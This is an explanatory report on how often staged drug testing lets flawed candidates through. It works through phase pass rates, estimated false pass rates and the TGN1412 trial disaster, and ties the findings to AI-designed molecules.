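# How Much Staged Testing Misses: Evidence from Drug Development Failures and Its Meaning for AI-Designed Molecules

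## How a drug candidate is tested and what a success rate measures

Drug development turns a molecule into a medicine that a regulator approves for sale. A company tests molecules in the laboratory, then in animals, then in three phases of trials in people, and drops some at each stage. Most molecules that pass the early tests fail a later one. How likely is a molecule that passes a laboratory test to have a flaw that the test could not show?

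Drug development is a good field for studying how much staged testing misses, because the industry has a long record of following candidates (molecules that a company is developing as medicines for a stated disease) from early checks to final results in patients. Those results often contradict the early checks. How much the early checks miss matters a good deal for molecules that companies now design with machine learning, since an early laboratory result is often the only evidence available so far.

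### One candidate, from the assay plate to the pharmacy

Suppose a drug candidate is a daily pill for chronic kidney disease. Its developer thinks a certain protein in kidney cells drives the scarring that slowly destroys the organ, and wants a molecule that blocks that protein. The protein is the target, the part of the body the drug has to act on. Patients want the pill to keep them off dialysis.

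Testing starts with a binding assay, a laboratory test of how tightly a molecule sticks to its target. A technician mixes the molecule with purified protein in a small well and gets a measurement within a day or so. Each run is cheap, so the developer can screen thousands of molecules and keep a handful. The Hepatitis B Foundation's *The Drug Discovery, Development and Approval Process* gives an old rule of thumb from the American industry association that, of 5,000 compounds entering preclinical tests (all the tests before the first human dose), five reach people and one reaches the market. The figures are undated and suspiciously round, so they are better treated as a rough illustration than as a measurement. A good binding result leaves almost every other question unanswered, including whether the molecule can get into a cell and whether blocking the protein helps the kidney.

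Next, the developer adds the molecule to living human kidney cells in a dish and checks over a few days for less scar tissue. This shows whether the molecule does anything inside a cell, but not whether the liver would break it down or whether it would poison the heart.

To test a kidney drug candidate in a living animal, researchers give a few dozen mice kidney disease, by surgery or with a toxin. They treat half the mice with the candidate and compare the two groups after some weeks or months. They cannot learn from this experiment whether a mouse whose kidneys failed in two weeks has the same illness as a person whose kidneys have been failing for twenty years.

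Toxicity tests in animals have their own rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues an international guideline, ICH M3(R2), that ties these tests to the scope and length of the human trial they support. The guideline requires data from a rodent and a non-rodent, such as a dog, minipig or monkey, according to *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies*, a project of NC3Rs, a British body that works to reduce animal testing. Two weeks of dosing in animals will generally support a human trial of up to two weeks. Longer trials need animal studies at least as long, though six months in rodents and nine in non-rodents are generally enough for any treatment beyond six months, as EUPATI's *Non clinical requirements before first in human studies* explains for patients. The MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* estimates that all the laboratory and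 animal work together takes between 2 and 6.5 years.

The groups are small, typically ten rats of each sex per dose, or only three or four of each sex for dogs or monkeys. Suppose the kidney pill damages the liver of one rat in a hundred. The chance of seeing at least one case in a group of twenty is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a rat's liver handles the molecule differently from a human one, testing more rats will not correct for that difference.

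Besides animals, developers may use human cells, organs-on-chips (small devices lined with living cells) or computer models at this stage, where these suit the question. FDA (2026) clarified this in a rule of 21 September that replaced "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The rule does not abolish animal studies or change the standard of evidence.

The developer now asks permission to give the drug to people. The agency has 30 days to review the application and can impose a hold, though it rarely does, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research. Phase I then enrols 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy volunteers, for several months. The aim is to find out how much of the drug a person can tolerate and how the body handles it. Phase I mostly can't show benefit, because healthy volunteers have no kidney disease to improve. However, *Why Are Clinical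 Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) notes that companies increasingly put patients into Phase I and measure surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. For the kidney pill, the surrogate endpoint might be the amount of protein in the urine.

In Phase II, up to several hundred people with kidney disease take the pill for several months to two years. Researchers study whether it seems to work, at what dose, and with what side effects. FDA describes these trials as too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial. If the developer relies on urine protein, the trial can also miss a drug's failure to help patients, because a drug can improve that measurement without delaying dialysis.

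In Phase III, the developer has to demonstrate a benefit, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. This phase also supplies most of the safety data, because rare side effects are more likely to appear in a larger group. A side effect that affects one person in a thousand has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once among 80 Phase I volunteers who take the drug, and a 78% chance among 1,500 Phase III patients who take it. Even then, a single case among people who are already ill is easy to attribute to the illness. A four-year trial of any size will also miss a harm that takes ten years to develop.

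For a long time, the FDA required two pivotal trials by default. In 2026, FDA officials Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Draft guidance followed in June, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026). The change is smaller than it sounds, because the agency can still demand two trials, and more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the US market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial behind them, according to the trade news site BioPharma Dive.

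In regulatory review, FDA specialists examine the developer's data and decide whether the drug's benefit justifies its risk. The review adds no new patients, so specialists can catch a bad analysis but are unlikely to detect a harm that no trial recorded. *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016), a study by the biotechnology trade association BIO, reports that review took an average of 1.6 years from filing to approval.

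After the pill goes on sale, monitoring continues indefinitely, and further studies (Phase IV) may follow several thousand patients. Harms that are rare or slow to develop can now show up. But kidney patients have many heart attacks anyway, so without a control group it is hard to tell whether the pill is causing more of them.

### How the industry counts success

The databases that track all this use simple arithmetic. BIO's study drew on one of them, Biomedtracker, and covered 9,985 moves out of a stage by 7,455 programmes at 1,103 companies. For each stage it computed a pass rate, which the industry calls the phase-transition success rate:

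pass rate = programmes advanced ÷ (programmes advanced + programmes suspended)

Suppose 20 programmes are in Phase II at some point during the decade. Six advance to Phase III, nine stop, and five are still running when the decade ends. The pass rate is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, because the calculation excludes the five unfinished programmes.

The likelihood of approval is the estimated chance that a candidate now entering a given stage will end up on sale. It is the product of the pass rates for that stage and every stage after it. If Phases I, II and III and the regulatory review each let through half, a candidate entering Phase I has a likelihood of approval of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. (The real figure for 2014 to 2023 was close to that, at 6.7%, by Chancellor's count.)

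This method resembles the calculation of life expectancy, which combines this year's death rates at every age without following any one generation. BIO acknowledges that its figure likewise does not follow each programme from its first trial to its last. The method can mislead when numbers are small. For acute myeloid leukaemia, companies filed four applications in the period and none were approved, so the overall likelihood of approval was calculated as zero, regardless of the success rates in earlier stages. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, object more generally to biases in the phase-to-phase method. They instead compared the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number of first approvals.

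BIO counts programmes, each of which is one drug for one disease, so the antibody Rituxan counts once for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and again for multiple sclerosis. A molecule that fails in four diseases and succeeds in a fifth therefore contributes four failures and one success, even though most people would say the drug succeeded. From 2006 to 2015, the success rate was 9.6% per programme, but 16.8% when BIO counted only each drug's most advanced disease. Which figure is right depends on why the drug fails. If the kidney pill poisons the liver, it will probably do so whatever disease it is used to treat, but if it only fails to help kidneys, it might still help lungs.

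Companies also suspend programmes because they run out of money, lose patent disputes or decide that a rival has taken the market. BIO counts these suspensions alongside those of drugs that did not work, which lowers the measured success rate. Lack of market potential is a leading cause of stopped programmes, according to Chancellor. However, large companies may never announce Phase I failures they consider too minor to report, which could raise the published Phase I pass rate.

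Even the terminology is confusing. The Knowledge Portal, an online survey of research on medicines, lists five names for measures of this kind. It defines "attrition rate" as the share of projects that passed, roughly the opposite of what most people would guess.

### Hidden flaws, false passes and false stops

A pass rate is the share of candidates that companies moved forward. It doesn't measure how often a check gave the wrong result, which is needed to answer the opening question.

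In this report, a hidden flaw is a property that a candidate already had when it passed a check and that later stops the candidate or harms patients. In a hypothetical example, ten candidates go through an animal toxicity test. Six have a hidden flaw that would damage a human liver, and four are sound. The test stops two of the flawed candidates and one sound candidate that rats happen to react badly to. The other seven go forward.

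The pass rate is 7 out of 10. The false pass rate, the share of flawed candidates that pass, is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The check also rejected one sound candidate, which is a false stop. Of the seven candidates that passed, four (57%) are flawed, compared with 60% of all candidates before the test, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

In general, if *b* is the share of candidates with a flaw before the check, *f* the false pass rate and *s* the share of sound candidates that the check wrongly stops, then

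chance of a flaw after a pass = *fb* ÷ [*fb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)]

With *b* = 0.6, *f* = 0.67 and *s* = 0.25, this gives the 57% above. If only a fifth of the starting candidates were flawed, the same test would leave 18% flawed among those that pass. The value of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, as well as on the test.

False pass rates can't be read directly from the industry's records, because nobody tests the stopped candidates in people. Later trials can reveal that four of the seven candidates that passed were flawed, but not how many of the three stopped candidates were. If the test had started with 44 flawed candidates and stopped 40 of them, it would be a fairly good test, with a false pass rate of 9%, but later trials would still find four failures among seven. False stops are even harder to find, because a good drug that nobody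 developed never appears in the trial data.

### Wrong answers and narrow questions

A flawed candidate can get past a check in two quite different ways.

Phase III is meant to establish whether a drug beats the comparison treatment in the patients enrolled, but a useless drug can appear to do so by luck. Prasad and Makary put the chance of this for an inert substance at 250 in 10,000 in one trial and about 6 in 10,000 in two, since it would have to succeed by chance in both (0.025 × 0.025).

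Volunteers can also distort a trial's results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous Phase I volunteer describes how participants hide symptoms from clinic staff, because anyone who reports an unexpected reaction risks exclusion from all of that company's later studies. Many also ignore the washout period, the wait of usually at least 30 days between experimental drugs, because waiting costs them income. The account draws on one person's experience and conversations with other volunteers and gives no rates, so the size of the problem is unknown, but the incentive is clear. If volunteers do behave like this, a trial could report a dose as tolerable when some of the people taking it felt ill. A second trial with similar volunteers would probably repeat the mistake, because repeating a trial reduces random error but not a bias that both trials share.

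In other cases, a test correctly answers a narrower question than the one people care about. However often an assay confirms that the kidney pill binds its target, the developer still won't know whether the pill keeps anyone off dialysis. Similarly, a toxicity study can correctly find that two weeks of dosing does rats no harm without showing whether the drug is safe for patients. Better technique won't answer these broader questions, so the developer needs a different test with higher predictive validity, meaning that its results correspond more closely to what happens in patients.

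The two problems can trade off against each other, as they do under the new FDA default. Prasad and Makary argue, correctly, that dubious endpoints or a substandard control group will mislead however many trials a company runs. They also argue that a modern candidate is seldom inert because so much laboratory science supports it, which amounts to saying that *b* is low. But the confirmatory evidence that may now replace a second trial includes mechanistic science and animal models, which bear on the narrower questions. How far they can substitute for another trial in patients depends on how often candidates with good laboratory and animal results have gone on to fail.

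## The industry record: estimating missed flaws from pass rates

Every drug candidate that enters Phase I has already passed laboratory and animal tests, but about fourteen in fifteen never reach the market. That estimate comes from Chancellor, who counted 10,954 programmes in Citeline's Biomedtracker database for 2014 to 2023. The pass rates were 47.3% in Phase I, 28.0% in Phase II, 55.0% in Phase III and 91.8% at regulatory review, which multiply to a 6.7% likelihood of approval.

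Earlier editions of this count came out higher, at 10.4%, then 9.6%, then 7.9%. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, reproduce the rates for the two oldest editions, with Phase III and review combined, and Schuhmacher and colleagues quote those for 2011 to 2020. Side by side, the four editions look like this:

| Period | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III and review | Likelihood of approval |
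|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 64.5% | 32.4% | 50.0% | 10.4% |
| 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 9.6% |
| 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 52.4% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 6.7% |

The periods overlap, so these aren't four independent measurements. Still, the Phase I pass rate has fallen seventeen percentage points, while Phase II's has fallen about four and the combined rate for Phase III and review has barely changed. If Phase I had kept its 2003–2011 pass rate and the later stages had done as they did in 2014–2023, the likelihood of approval would be 9.1%, so Phase I accounts for about two-thirds of the decline.

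Updates since 2023 suggest little change. The health data company IQVIA reported in *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) that Phase III success improved from 2023 to 2024. Its research director, Roland, wrote in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026) that industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before.

Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives a higher average success rate of 42%, up from 31% in 2024. But that average covers only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, which tends to raise it. It also counts trials instead of programmes. Wong and colleagues found that a programme runs about two trials in Phase II and nearly three in Phase III, so a company can have a successful trial and still drop the drug.

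### Why some counts are twice as high

Wong and colleagues themselves estimated the likelihood of approval at 13.8%, using 41,040 industry-sponsored development paths from January 2000 to October 2015. When they applied the usual phase-to-phase method to the same data, they got 6.9%. The gap is therefore probably due to the method rather than the different years or the larger sample.

The doubling comes from how Wong and colleagues handle trials missing from the database. Suppose it contains Phase II trials for ten finished programmes, three of which advanced. Five more programmes appear in Phase III with no Phase II trial on file. The usual method ignores those five and gives a Phase II pass rate of 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. Wong and colleagues reason that a programme in Phase III must have got past Phase II, so they add the five to both the successes and the total. That gives 8 ÷ 15, or 53%. In the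 real data, this kind of correction raised the Phase I pass rate from 38.8% to 66.4%.

Wong and colleagues are right that missing successes lower the usual estimate. But they can infer a missing trial only when the programme reappears in a later phase, so they miss failures in trials that nobody recorded, which raises their estimate. They argue that such gaps are small because journals now require researchers to register trials in advance. Their method also has an error that lowers the estimate, because it counts a programme as failed if it shows no activity for 360 days after Phase I, 540 after Phase II or 900 after Phase III, and some of those programmes are presumably just slow. The true rate for the period probably lies between 6.9% and 13.8%.

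Their corrected rates have one practical drawback. As DIA Global Forum's *What Are the Chances of Getting a Cancer Drug Approved?* explains, stage rates from this method do not multiply to the overall rate, so nobody can use them to follow a group of candidates from stage to stage. (An Excel formatting problem also put wrong numbers in the Phase II and III columns of the original tables, as Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Corrigendum*, acknowledged.)

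Schuhmacher and colleagues found that first approvals equaled 14.3% of Phase I entrants at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. Their count excludes later approvals of the same drug for other diseases. AbbVie has won many of these for Humira (eight adult diseases and four in children), and the researchers suggest that this strategy may explain why AbbVie had the lowest rate, 8.1%. Amgen had the highest, 22.8%.

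The 14.3% is an average of the company rates, so Eisai's 38 molecules count as much as Pfizer's 234. Pooling all the companies gives 274 approvals from 2,092 molecules, or 13.1%. The choice of companies matters more than the averaging method. Schuhmacher and colleagues included only companies that had existed throughout the period and had been consistently successful at research, which is close to selecting on the outcome. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* compares drug development to a lottery and warns that the companies in the data tend to be those that have already won.

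The highest pass rate, 21.6%, comes from Wong and colleagues' data when each drug is counted only for the disease where its development got furthest. Even by that count, nearly four in five drugs fail after passing all of their developers' laboratory and animal tests.

### Differences between diseases

The likelihood of approval varies widely by disease area. In Chancellor's data, it is 19.1% for a blood disease programme entering Phase I, compared with 17.0% in dermatology, 8.4% in infectious disease, 5.3% in neurology, 4.7% in cancer and 4.5% in respiratory disease. For the hypothetical kidney pill, it would be 6.4%, slightly below average. Cancer has made up a growing share of the industry's programmes, which lowers the overall figure.

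These rankings are shaky because they depend on how each study calculates its rates and defines its categories. Wong and colleagues put cardiovascular drugs at 25.5%, whereas Chancellor puts them at 6.0%. Most of the gap comes from the method, since Wong and colleagues' own phase-to-phase figure is 9.5%. They also put drugs for rare diseases at 6.2%, compared with BIO's earlier figure of 25.3%, partly because BIO left cancers out of its "rare disease" category. Without cancers, Wong and colleagues' figure rises to 13.6%.

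Small samples make some pass rates noisy. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports that psychiatry had the worst record outside cancer in 2006–2015, at 6.2%. In Chancellor's later count, psychiatry is above average, at 8.8%. Psychiatric drugs may have improved, but the earlier figure rests on only 169 moves out of a stage, spread over four stages.

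Some of the variation also depends on which patients a company enrols. Wong and colleagues compared programmes that used a biomarker (a measurable sign such as a gene mutation) to select patients with programmes that did not. The likelihood of approval was 10.3% with selection and 5.5% without; in cancer, it was 10.7% and 1.6%. If selection caused even part of these gaps, some hidden flaws lie in the match between a molecule and a group of patients, and testing the molecule alone would not find them. But the advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues also counted trials that were only evaluating a new biomarker. They suspect that trials of unproven biomarkers fail more often. The original gaps may also arise partly because companies select patients mostly where they already understand the disease well.

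### Following a thousand candidates

Chancellor's rates allow a first estimate of how many flawed candidates each phase lets through. Take 1,000 candidates entering Phase I:

| Stage | Enter | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1,000 | 473 | 527 |
| Phase II | 473 | 132 | 341 |
| Phase III | 132 | 73 | 59 |
| Review | 73 | 67 | 6 |

For simplicity, we assume that every candidate stopped in testing had a hidden flaw, so no stage ever stops a sound one. Under this assumption, the 67 approved drugs are the only sound candidates that entered, and the other 933 were flawed from the start.

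All 67 sound candidates are among the 473 that pass Phase I, so the other 406 are flawed. The false pass rate for Phase I is 406 ÷ 933, or about 44%.

Those 406 flawed candidates enter Phase II. Of the 132 candidates that pass it, 132 − 67 = 65 are flawed, so the false pass rate is 65 ÷ 406, or 16%.

In Phase III, 6 of the 65 flawed candidates pass (73 − 67 = 6), or about 9%. Review then catches all six, but only because the calculation assumes that every approved drug is sound.

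On these assumptions, 93% of candidates are flawed when they enter Phase I. The share falls to 86% among those that pass Phase I, 50% among those that pass Phase II, and 8% among those that pass Phase III. Phase I eliminates more candidates than any other stage, but passing it should make an investor only slightly more optimistic about a drug.

The 86% is more reliable than the other numbers here because it follows directly from the later pass rates (1 − 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.918). That share of candidates fails after passing Phase I whether or not the assumptions are true, and the assumptions are needed only to call those candidates "flawed".

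The Phase III estimate is much more sensitive to a few misclassified drugs. Suppose five of the 67 approved drugs later turn out to do more harm than good. Phase III would then have passed 11 of 70 flawed candidates, and its false pass rate would rise from 9% to 16%. The same five drugs would hardly change the Phase I figure, because far more flawed candidates enter Phase I than reach Phase III.

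By the industry's old rule of thumb, five of every 5,000 compounds tested reach human trials and one is approved. On the same assumptions, the preclinical tests would pass four of the 4,999 flawed compounds, a false pass rate below 0.1%. Four of the five compounds that pass would still be flawed, because nearly all the compounds tested were flawed.

The 0.1% isn't a reliable measurement, though. A chemist might make fifty close relatives of one molecule and keep the best, and many of the other forty-nine could have been good drugs. Counting all forty-nine as flaws that the tests caught makes the tests look far better than they are.

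### Candidates that stopped for other reasons

The assumption that every stop is due to a flaw is false, because companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons. The question is how much this error changes the estimate.

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 datasets on why candidates failed in human trials between 1963 and 2016. (NAMs, or new approach methodologies, are laboratory and computer methods that could replace animal tests.) On average, biological reasons such as poor efficacy, toxicity or the way the body handles the drug accounted for about 77% of failures, and commercial, strategic and other reasons accounted for 23.5%. The total is slightly more than 100%, probably because some candidates failed for several reasons. In 27 of the 36 datasets, biological reasons accounted for at least 70% of failures.

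Several of the authors work for Doctors Against Animal Experiments or the European Coalition to End Animal Experiments, and others work for companies that develop alternatives, including the organ-chip maker Emulate. They have a stake in finding a high share of biological failures, which would support their case that animal tests predict human results badly. But they registered their protocol in advance, and two reviewers extracted the data independently. They also counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, which works against their argument because a company that gives no reason for dropping a drug may well be withholding a bad result.

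To correct for the non-biological stops, one can treat them as censored, which means removing them from the calculation as if those programmes were still running. In Phase I, that leaves 77% of the 52.7% that stopped, so the pass rate becomes

47.3 ÷ (47.3 + 0.77 × 52.7) = 53.8%

The same correction gives 33.6% for Phase II, 61.3% for Phase III and 93.6% for review. Multiplying these by the corrected Phase I rate raises the likelihood of approval from 6.7% to 10.4%. The false pass rates become 48% for Phase I, 18% for Phase II and 9% for Phase III, and 81% of candidates that pass Phase I later fail.

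So the correction makes only a small difference, and it probably overstates how well the drugs would have done. It assumes that candidates dropped for commercial reasons would have done as well as the rest, but companies surely lose commercial interest more easily in a drug with mediocre data.

The 77% figure is an average over half a century, and commercial stops may be more common now. Chancellor describes a crowded cancer field in which only the most distinctive drugs have reasonable commercial prospects. But even if biology accounted for only half of all stops at every stage, the likelihood of approval would rise to about 19%, and four out of five candidates entering Phase I would still have had a flaw that the earlier tests missed.

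### Sound candidates that never got through

The other assumption, that no stage ever stops a sound candidate, is harder to test. In the notation used earlier, with *b* for the share of flawed candidates going in, *f* for the false pass rate and *s* for the share of sound candidates wrongly stopped,

pass rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) + *bf*

The first term is the share of candidates that are sound and pass, and the second is the share that are flawed and pass. Chancellor's data give only the sum, which is 28% for Phase II.

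Suppose we knew that 70% of the candidates entering Phase II were flawed. With a pass rate of 28%, if Phase II wrongly stopped 10% of the sound candidates, the sound ones that passed would make up 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of all entrants. Flawed candidates that passed would make up the remaining 1%, so the false pass rate, the share of flawed candidates that pass, would be about 1%. It would be 10% if Phase II wrongly stopped 30% of the sound candidates, and 23% if it wrongly stopped 60%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between these cases, because the pass rate gives only one equation for two unknowns, the false pass rate and the share of sound candidates wrongly stopped.

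Would it help to use all the stages together? Suppose Phases I, II and III each wrongly stop the same share of the sound candidates that reach them, while review makes no mistakes. The number of sound entrants then has to be large enough for 67 to survive:

| Sound candidates wrongly stopped in each phase | Sound among 1,000 entrants | False pass rate, Phase I | False pass rate, Phase II | False pass rate, Phase III | Flawed share of those that pass Phase I |
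|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67 | 44% | 16% | 9% | 86% |
| 20% | 131 | 42% | 13% | 12% | 78% |
| 40% | 310 | 42% | 7% | 28% | 61% |

Every row matches Chancellor's four pass rates exactly. In the bottom row, Phase III misses three times as many of the flawed candidates that reach it as in the top row, and the industry discards between three and four good drugs for each one it sells.

That seems like too many, but the right number is hard to determine. A Phase II trial with too few patients, or with the wrong dose, can easily miss a real benefit. The pass rates rule out some extreme cases. For example, each phase can't have wrongly stopped half of its sound candidates, because 134 sound ones would then have to pass Phase II for 67 to pass Phase III, and only 132 candidates of any kind passed Phase II.

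The Phase I figure stays between 42% and 44% in the table because the calculation assumes the same error rate in every phase. If companies ignored all their Phase I data and advanced 47.3% of candidates at random, 67 of 141 sound candidates and 406 of 859 flawed ones would pass, and every later number would be exactly what Chancellor reports. Doctors can see from the trials themselves that Phase I picks up intolerable side effects, but the pass rate can't show this because it would be the same if selection were random.

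False pass rates of 44%, 16% and 9% are therefore best treated as what the record would imply if companies never discarded a good drug. Under that assumption, about 0.6% of flawed candidates get through all three phases. This figure is the product of the three rates, which can be multiplied because each covers only the flawed candidates that survived the phase before. A fourth trial resembling Phase III should not be expected to reduce the share another elevenfold, because it would tend to miss the same flaws.

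### Falling pass rates and stricter tests

The change in Phase I is even larger in Chancellor's three-year figures, where the pass rate fell from more than 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023. This drop does not necessarily mean that the candidates got much worse.

Chancellor's explanation is that companies now look for early signs of efficacy in Phase I, as well as for safety problems. Candidates that would once have passed Phase I and failed Phase II now stop in Phase I, before anyone has paid for a larger trial.

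This can improve the test while lowering the pass rate. Suppose 1,000 candidates enter Phase I, and 100 of them are sound. An old-style trial passes all 100 sound candidates and 650 of the 900 flawed ones, for a pass rate of 75%. A new-style trial passes the same 100 sound candidates but only 300 flawed ones, for a pass rate of 40%. The false pass rate falls from 72% to 33%, and the company runs 350 fewer Phase II programmes.

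The same ambiguity affects any high pass rate. For example, Roland reports a 75% Phase I pass rate for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, which is about the same as the rate for the whole industry in 2006–2008.

If stricter testing were the only cause, though, the Phase II pass rate should have risen, because the candidates entering Phase II would be better on average. In the example, the pass rate of a Phase II trial that passes every sound candidate and 16% of the flawed ones would rise from 27% to 37%. The overall likelihood of approval should also have stayed the same, because stopping a doomed drug earlier doesn't change how many sound ones there are.

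Neither happened. Between 2003–2011 and 2014–2023, the Phase II pass rate fell from 32.4% to 28.0% and the likelihood of approval fell by more than a third, so something else must have changed as well.

One possible explanation is that the new Phase I stops more sound drugs. A surrogate endpoint measured in a few dozen patients is an unreliable guide to whether a drug works, so a company that acts on it will sometimes drop one that does. Chancellor also points to increasing competition in cancer and suggests that the easiest targets may have gone first. Stopping more drugs for commercial reasons and pursuing harder targets would both lower the likelihood of approval without making any test worse at finding flaws. An industry that only copied existing drugs would have a high success rate, and Chancellor suggests that a lower rate might be welcome if it means companies are taking bigger risks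 on diseases such as Alzheimer's.

Success rates also rose again after the decline. Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, in *Trends in clinical success rates*, found that the likelihood of getting from Phase I to launch fell from 16.4% in 1996–1999 to 7.5% in 2008–2011, then recovered to 11.6% in 2012–2014. Wong and colleagues' phase-to-phase figures showed a similar dip, from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013, followed by a rise. They offer several possible reasons for the recovery, including better patient selection and the arrival of cancer immunotherapies such as nivolumab, which won five approvals within eleven months.

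They also warn that their data overstates the success rate for the final year. A programme that finished a trial recently may not have gone without news for long enough to count as a failure, while one that has advanced counts as a success straight away. Other success rates are likely to be somewhat too high in their most recent few years for the same reason.

### Six decades of failure rates

Over a longer period, the failure rate has gone down and come back up. Filipova and colleagues gathered 60 estimates from 25 publications of the share of candidates that enter Phase I and never win approval:

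| Decade | Mean failure rate | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s (from 1963) | 89.7% | 14 |
| 1970s | 80.8% | 14 |
| 1980s | 79.5% | 8 |
| 1990s | 88.1% | 5 |
| 2000s | 90.7% | 11 |
| 2010s (to 2017) | 90.8% | 8 |

They conclude, "with high certainty", that about 91% of candidates failed in the 2010s, with no detectable improvement since the 1960s. The 2010s figure is well supported because independent counts come close to it, but the evidence for the comparison with the 1960s is much weaker.

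The early numbers come mostly from surveys of companies, often covering fewer than 100 drugs and seldom more than 300. The highest failure rate in the collection, 98.2%, comes from a single publication and covers 333 drugs that American firms tested between 1963 and 1966. The lowest, 68.8%, covers just 64 drugs that non-American firms developed between 1983 and 1986, when the rate for American firms was 80.1%. Filipova and colleagues took simple averages, so a survey of 58 drugs counts as much as a database of 21,143.

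The estimates also overlap. Most of the publications don't name the drugs they cover, so nobody can tell how often the same failure is counted more than once. Even estimates for similar years can disagree. One study put the failure rate at 89% for 1991 to 2000, and another, using a different database and different companies, put it at 81% for 1989 to 2002.

The decades are also hard to compare because Biomedtracker counts programmes, while many older surveys counted drugs, and counting programmes gives a higher failure rate. In Biomedtracker's figures for 2003 to 2011, which Wong and colleagues reproduce, the failure rate was 84.7% when each drug was counted only for the disease in which it had advanced furthest, and 89.6% when all programmes were counted. This five-point gap is nearly half of the eleven-point rise since the 1980s, so the industry may have got worse at picking drugs by much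 less than the raw figures suggest.

Filipova and colleagues argue that the persistent failures, most of them biological, show that animal-based preclinical tests do not predict human responses adequately. Their data are consistent with that, since every one of those biological failures had passed the tests in use at the time. But their review deliberately excludes preclinical results, so it cannot be used to calculate a false pass rate for animal tests. The tests may also have improved even though the failure rate stayed flat, because new drugs could have faced harder diseases or had to beat stronger existing treatments.

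## TGN1412 and fialuridine: toxicity that animal tests did not show

TGN1412 and fialuridine both devastated people in early trials after animals had tolerated much larger doses. TGN1412 took about an hour to do its damage, and fialuridine about three months. Scientists have since worked out much of the biology, so the two drugs show in some detail how a dangerous molecule gets past an animal toxicity test. (Animal tests of whether a drug works have failures of their own, such as NXY-059, a stroke drug that worked in animals and failed in patients.)

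### TGN1412

The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412 to treat the blood cancer B-cell lymphoma and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It is an antibody, a large protein that binds to one specific target, in this case a receptor on T cells called CD28. T cells are white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. They normally need two signals to become active, one through their main receptor and one through CD28. TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone, so immunologists call it a superagonist.

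TGN1412 is an antibody that activates T cells. In preclinical tests, it and similar antibodies mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells, so it might treat diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who treated the trial's volunteers, reports that the preclinical tests showed a temporary rise in lymphocytes (the white cells that include T cells) and no detectable toxicity.

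TeGenero had good reason to rely on monkeys. Attarwala (2010) explains in *TGN1412* that the antibody binds poorly to rodent CD28 but strongly to the CD28 of cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys. Monkeys received up to 50 mg/kg every week for four weeks without apparent harm. The first human dose was 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times lower.

On 13 March 2006, staff at a private trial unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412 to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the drug were ill. Their median level of TNF-alpha, a cytokine (a protein that immune cells release to drive inflammation), rose from 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre in the first hour and to nearly 4,700 by the fourth. Their median lymphocyte count fell by 97% within eight hours, whereas lymphocytes had increased in the animals.

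Within 12 to 16 hours of the infusion, the men were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal clotting throughout the body. All six needed dialysis, and two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All survived, though one had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

Regulators tested the same batch and found no contamination or errors in how the drug was made or given. A government expert group found no evidence of any cause except the antibody acting on its intended target, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*.

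The short gap between infusions made things worse. At ten-minute intervals, the eighth man's infusion would have started 70 minutes after the first man's, and the earliest headache began 50 minutes after infusion. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already showing ill effects when the last one got his dose. A longer gap might have spared the other five men who received the drug, though not the first.

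### Why the monkeys stayed well

One early suspicion was that monkey CD28 differs slightly from human CD28 where the antibody attaches. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) reports that the outer part of the receptor was identical to the human one in the 25 monkeys sequenced. The antibody also attached to monkey T cells about as well as to human ones, but it did not trigger the surge of calcium inside the monkey cells that accompanies activation.

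The most likely explanation is that different cells carry CD28 in humans and monkeys. Some T cells persist after an infection as effector memory T cells, which can release cytokines quickly when stimulated again. Human effector memory cells keep their CD28, but those of macaques (the group that includes both test species) lose it as they mature, according to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* (2016). So in monkeys the antibody had nothing to bind to on the cells that probably caused the harm in people. Laboratory rodents would have been no better, because they live in conditions too clean for them to develop these memory cells.

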